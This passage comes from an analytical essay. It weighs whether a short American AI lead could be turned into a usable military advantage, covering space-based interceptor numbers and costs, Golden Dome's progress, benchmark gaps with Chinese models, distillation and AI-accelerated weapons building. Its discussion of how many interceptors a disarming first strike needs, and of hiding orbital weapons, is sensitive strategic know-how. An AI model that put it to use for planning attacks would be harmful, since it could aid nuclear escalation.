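A faster reaction helps more against faster missiles, but it offsets only a small part of the increase in interceptors needed. If China cut its missiles' burn time to 100 seconds, the United States would need more than three times as many interceptors as before, even if it halved its reaction time. In the submarine case, 100-second missiles would raise the number needed from 16,700 to about 83,000. That is within Pimpale's 100,000 but would cost about $360 billion at Lair and colleagues' price.

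This change would take China and Russia time. They would have to design, test and produce new missiles, and the old ones would remain vulnerable until then. But Russia has already moved in this direction. Its Topol-M missile reportedly burns much faster than the Topol it replaced, to complicate missile defence. In 2017 Russia also tested a design that gives each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that once the warheads separate from the missile, one interceptor can hit only one of them.

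A rival could also add missiles. The cost-exchange argument applies again, but each extra missile at Hami would require about 250 more interceptors in orbit instead of one. Those would cost the defender roughly $5.5 billion at CBO's price, $1.1 billion at Lair and colleagues' and $50 million at Pimpale's. A new missile would almost certainly cost China less than the first two amounts, but its cost could be close to the third.

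**Attacks on the satellites.** Of the 27,000 interceptors, only about 110 would be within reach of the silo field at any moment, so a rival could open a gap by disabling a small fraction of the constellation. A 1990 study at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the weapons in that study. Both countries also have lasers that can dazzle satellites, and US officials say that Russia is working on an orbital nuclear weapon that could damage satellites over a wide area.

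Pimpale replies that a country that had just suffered a first strike would have few launch sites left and little ability to coordinate them. He is probably right about ground-based weapons, most of which an attacker could target in advance. His argument is weaker for weapons already in orbit, or for a rival that attacked the constellation in a crisis before any first strike.

**Other ways to deliver a warhead.** A boost-phase defence can stop anything launched on a large rocket. That includes hypersonic gliders, and missiles that fly over the South Pole to avoid American radars, as Vladimir Putin says Sarmat can. It cannot stop cruise missiles or Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. Pimpale regards these as lesser threats, because most of the aircraft and submarines that carry them would not survive a first strike and ordinary defences could deal with the rest. He admits that Burevestnik,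 Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, would be harder to eliminate, since crews could launch it from deep inside Russia.

Lair and colleagues conclude that space-based interceptors are not worth the money or the reactions they would provoke. Their case is strong when the defence faces an intact Chinese or Russian force. They give less attention to a defence that only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, which their own formula makes look much more achievable. They concede that a constellation of interceptors could limit the harm from Russia's Sarmat missile. In the text, they put the cost of a constellation with two interceptors per missile at about $4 billion, but the figures in their table imply nearly $23 billion.

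### Golden Dome's progress

Supporters of Golden Dome mostly make a more modest case than Pimpale's. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said in 2025 that the government had a responsibility to protect its citizens from new threats and American space companies would solve the technical problems. A defence against North Korea would not have to stop hundreds of missiles. CBO describes its version as far more capable than today's defences, although Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have. The American Physical Society accepts that even a limited defence might deter some attacks or add to American bargaining power, but did not try to judge how much.

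The programme is still at an early stage. Its first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In August, Mullick's *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (2026) reported that the two companies had finished important ground tests. The Space Force has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies for work on space-based interceptors. It expects to start connecting them to the rest of the system in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The tests fit AI's strengths because software is the part it can improve soonest, but they provide little evidence of whether an interceptor can hit a missile or what one will cost.

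Funding has become a problem for Golden Dome. Congress approved roughly $24 billion in 2025, and Guetlein's office had committed 90% of its funding by the following August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). For 2027 the administration asked for about $17 billion and counted on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, for much of it. Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) reports that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, cut the request in November and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion in ordinary annual funding for work that the administration had hoped to pay for in other ways. Even the full request would have been less than half of what CBO's interceptors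 would cost in an average year.

China may already have gone further by firing a projectile from a satellite at a missile in flight in October 2026, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It was the first publicly known test of its kind, and it is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. The Pentagon said it was aware of the incident. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, reports that the tracking company LeoLabs reviewed its past data on the satellite, Shiyan-33, and found only minor signs of unusual behaviour, too little to confirm a weapons test. Independent observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

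Shiyan-33 is about 10 metres long, so it is probably far from being an interceptor that China could build by the thousand. A single test also does not show whether such weapons could stop a salvo. But the test makes it harder to assume that only the United States would have them, and they could be useful without hitting missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that US officials also see the technology as a threat to American satellites. Those would include any interceptors that Golden Dome puts in orbit.

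## Could a lead last long enough to be used?

An AI lead is of military use only if the leader can build something with it before its rivals respond. Pimpale expects the building to take two to five years, while most recent estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind the best American ones. Comparing those two figures directly is too simple, because a rival that catches up in AI still has to build its own weapons or countermeasures. Counting from the day the leader has good enough AI, the period in which it could use its advantage is

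window = *d* + *r* − *b*

Here *b* is the time the leader needs to design, build and deploy its weapons, *d* is the delay before the rival starts to respond, and *r* is the time the response takes. If the result is negative, the rival is ready first. If the response requires equally good AI, it cannot start until the rival has caught up, so *d* is at least as long as the lead. But a response that needs no advanced AI, such as keeping more submarines at sea, can start as soon as the rival notices the threat.

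The figures below are in months and, apart from the seven-month lead, are invented.

| Case | *d* | *r* | *b* | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival catches up in AI, then builds a similar system | 7 | 36 | 36 | 7 |
| The rival has a simpler answer | 7 | 12 | 36 | −17 |
| The rival has a simpler answer but notices nothing for 30 months | 30 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| The rival has a simpler answer, but AI halves the leader's building time | 7 | 12 | 18 | 1 |

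A short lead can be enough if the rival's response takes as long as the leader's programme, but it is worth very little if the rival can respond quickly.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

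Government tests in 2026 gave similar results. In April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. CNAS gave a range of 3 to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation.

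The size of the measured American lead depends heavily on the test. On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Park's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) reported that later that month Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was fourth on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the top American model. Artificial Analysis then revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. By early December Kimi was twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65, according to Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Newer American models explain some of the change, but Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the old tests had failed to show a real gap.

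CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support that view:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing reported bugs in public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

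The first two tests are too easy to show differences between the best models. The gaps are widest on an unpublished test, which no company could have prepared its model for, and on building cyberattacks, which has the most obvious military use. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

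Converting points into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024. One comparison on that index puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of just over four months at that rate. But Epoch AI also reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been eight points and four months behind the best closed ones, which implies a rise of about 24 points a year. At that rate, five points is two and a half months. The blogger scaling01 also notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to match a Chinese model to a slightly better or slightly worse American one, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

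These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not make public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American companies also withhold their strongest models for a time. For released models, a gap of four to eight months is a reasonable summary, with a wider gap for cyberattacks and difficult software work.

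### How distillation shortens the lead

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, along with any reasoning the stronger model shows. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's internals. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that this threatens a military that builds on commercial models, because a rival can copy much of what those models do without breaking into any military system.

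Elbaum illustrates how cheap distillation is with a 2023 Stanford model that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained. A Chinese company likewise needs a good model of its own, and the chips to train it, before answers from American models can improve it much.

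The largest public figures come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, collects them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Anthropic says the operators behind the Alibaba exchanges used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks. Intermediaries known as "transfer stations" can hide where such requests come from. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The counts cover different periods, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified them.

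On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms". In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals". They have a point, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of service. US developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models.

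Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. SCSP, however, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, though test scores cannot show how much of the progress came from those advances and how much from copying. In SCSP's chart, the gap on Epoch's index falls from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then widens to about nine by November 2025. The low point followed DeepSeek's release of R1. DeepSeek has by far the smallest total in Anthropic's list, although it could have learned from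 other companies' models.

The cause matters because it affects whether the United States could lengthen its lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that depend on American chips, models or know-how. Cutting off access could double or triple the lead without any new American breakthrough if the second group is large, but would hardly change it if that group is small. Distillation can only bring a follower close to a model that the follower can query. A company that used its best model only internally would prevent rivals from distilling it, but would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

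### Building times and Amdahl's law

Weapons programmes progress much more slowly than AI models. Generous and colleagues give the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which formally began construction in 2020 and is due in 2031. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A seven-month lead would cover about 5% of the submarine's 11 years, and 12% to 29% of the two to five years in Pimpale's estimate.

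AI could shorten such programmes, but only up to a point. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. If a programme normally takes *T* years, AI cannot shorten a share *f* of that time, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the new total is

*T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*)

If half of a ten-year programme is testing and construction that AI cannot shorten, AI can at most halve the total time, however capable it is. Doing the other half ten times as fast would cut the total to five and a half years, and doing it instantly would cut it to five.

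An 11-year programme could fit into Pimpale's two to five years only if the part that AI cannot shorten took up no more than 18–45% of the original time. That looks difficult for the Columbia submarine, because the 11 years are mostly construction and design work began earlier. But Golden Dome is a closer comparison than a submarine for the satellites and interceptors Pimpale has in mind, which are small and could be mass-produced. Even on the Space Force's schedule, the first connected interceptors will arrive in 2028, about three years after Trump's order, with full deployment still to come.

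The share that AI cannot shorten can also shrink. Engineers can replace some physical tests with simulations, and Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs up to 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. They estimate that faster computers alone would not have achieved this until 2045. Robots might eventually speed up construction too. But simulation works best where the physics is well understood and there is plenty of data to check it against, and neither condition is fully met for an attack on a rival's nuclear forces.

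Slow building can hurt the defender just as much. Generous and colleagues worry that if AI revealed a weakness in the American deterrent, the United States could not modify its submarines and warheads in time. They propose preparing many different ways of retaliating, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. In the formula, this makes *r* much shorter. They acknowledge that it could also set off a destabilising arms race.

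### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI took over AI research, because the country in front would also improve its AI faster. Pimpale calls this a "flywheel effect". He suspects that leading companies are close together today mainly because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. Governments might stop these leaks once they treat AI research as a matter of national security.

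Whether the lead gets longer depends on whether the follower's research also speeds up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. China reaches the same point seven months later, by which time the United States has made 70 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese research then also becomes ten times faster, the gap in capability stays that large, but China is still only seven months behind. The United States would have each new capability for only seven months before China matched it, which is not long enough to build a new generation of weapons.

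Now suppose that a shortage of chips limits China to five times the old pace. A year later it would be 13 months behind by the usual measure, the time since the leader had an equally good model. But it would need 26 months to reach the American level at that point, because it moves at half the speed. That would fall within Pimpale's two to five years. These speeds are all invented, but they illustrate that a fast leader gains a long lead only if the follower stays slower.

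Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI can do some research of the highest quality. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" reports that in October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. Tilmanr and Schaeffer cite METR's November assessment of how AI is accelerating research at Anthropic as one of the updates suggesting that powerful AI may arrive sooner. Qi thinks self-improving AI may already be helping American companies widen their lead. The latest scores fit this view, but it is hard to tell whether they reflect self-improvement or a new test and a few strong releases.

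Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, but he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right on both counts, the lead is only partly protected, because a departing employee can take an algorithm to a competitor, but a data centre full of chips is much harder to copy.

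An older forecast offers a partial test of the flywheel. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In early December 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62. Three companies with plenty of chips are still very close, so no runaway effect is visible yet, but the prediction was about the years after 2026.

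The evidence on engineering design is thinner. Generous and colleagues report that NASA uses AI in designing complex systems and that major chip companies have changed how they lay out chips because of it. But Google researchers found in "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the leading models' mistakes on questions that are easy for people, and that extra reasoning helped little. Engineers work with drawings and physical objects, so AI that can prove theorems may still be unreliable at designing interceptors.

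### Why organisations may set the pace

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think how soon AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

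Much of the work in a weapons programme is open-ended, such as deciding what to build, negotiating budgets, judging whether a test was realistic and persuading commanders to change their plans. The results are also harder to check than a proof, which a computer can verify in minutes, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a nuclear rival. In software, tools that multiplied the amount of code programmers wrote raised releases by only about 30%, which suggests that speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by much less.

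However, bureaucracy slows down both sides. If it adds two years to both *b* and *r*, the window stays the same. The delay favours the defender only if the defender's response requires less change than the leader's programme, as it often does. For example, a navy already knows how to send another submarine on patrol, but nobody has yet run a constellation of tens of thousands of interceptors.

### Hiding the programme or announcing it

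Secrecy would help the leader by increasing *d*. In the invented figures above, hiding for 30 months turned a 17-month deficit into a six-month window. Pimpale suggests that a country could pass off weapons in orbit as an unrelated project, such as data centres in space. A country would also need to conceal any nuclear weapons in orbit because they would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

However, secrecy would slow construction. Engineers could not test openly, fewer people could know what they were working on, and the government could not tell suppliers why it suddenly wanted thousands of infrared sensors. Tests in space are especially hard to hide. China's suspected interceptor test in October 2026 involved only one satellite, and newspapers reported it within weeks.

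An open programme can use the whole economy and might persuade a rival to give in without fighting, but it reduces *d* to almost nothing for any response that does not need advanced AI. Russia and China, for example, were objecting to Golden Dome within four months of Trump's order, several years before the first interceptor could be in service. A rival could also respond to an open programme by sabotaging the leader's AI projects.

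The leader faces a similar choice over whether to release the AI itself. Elbaum proposes a compromise in which the Pentagon gets exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. This would delay distillation by rivals, but the current voluntary framework allows only 30 days, and Pimpale thinks building the weapons would take at least two years.

### Signs that a lead was becoming durable

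A single set of test results would not show that one country was pulling away for good, because the gap has narrowed and widened several times since 2023. Several other observations would be more informative:

- The gap on difficult, unpublished tests grows over several rounds of releases and passes 14 months, the longest in Epoch AI's data. A gap of more than two years would bring it within Pimpale's range.
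- Chinese progress slows markedly after American companies block distillation or chip smuggling. That would show that much of it had depended on American technology.
- One American company pulls far ahead of the others. If AI research really compounds, the effect should appear between companies with similar numbers of chips as well as between countries.
- The share of AI research that needs people keeps falling, and models improve faster as a result. More code or more experiments would not be enough.
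- Satellites, missiles or interceptors go from design to successful testing in a fraction of the usual time. This is the most important sign for a military advantage, and also one of the easiest for rivals to see.

A lead would look less likely to last long enough to be used if a Chinese model matched the American frontier on unpublished tests without access to American outputs, or if hardware programmes kept missing their dates while the models improved. A lead could also last in software alone. The leader would then keep its advantage in intelligence analysis and cyber operations, but would still be waiting for the interceptors and sensors that a disarming first strike requires.
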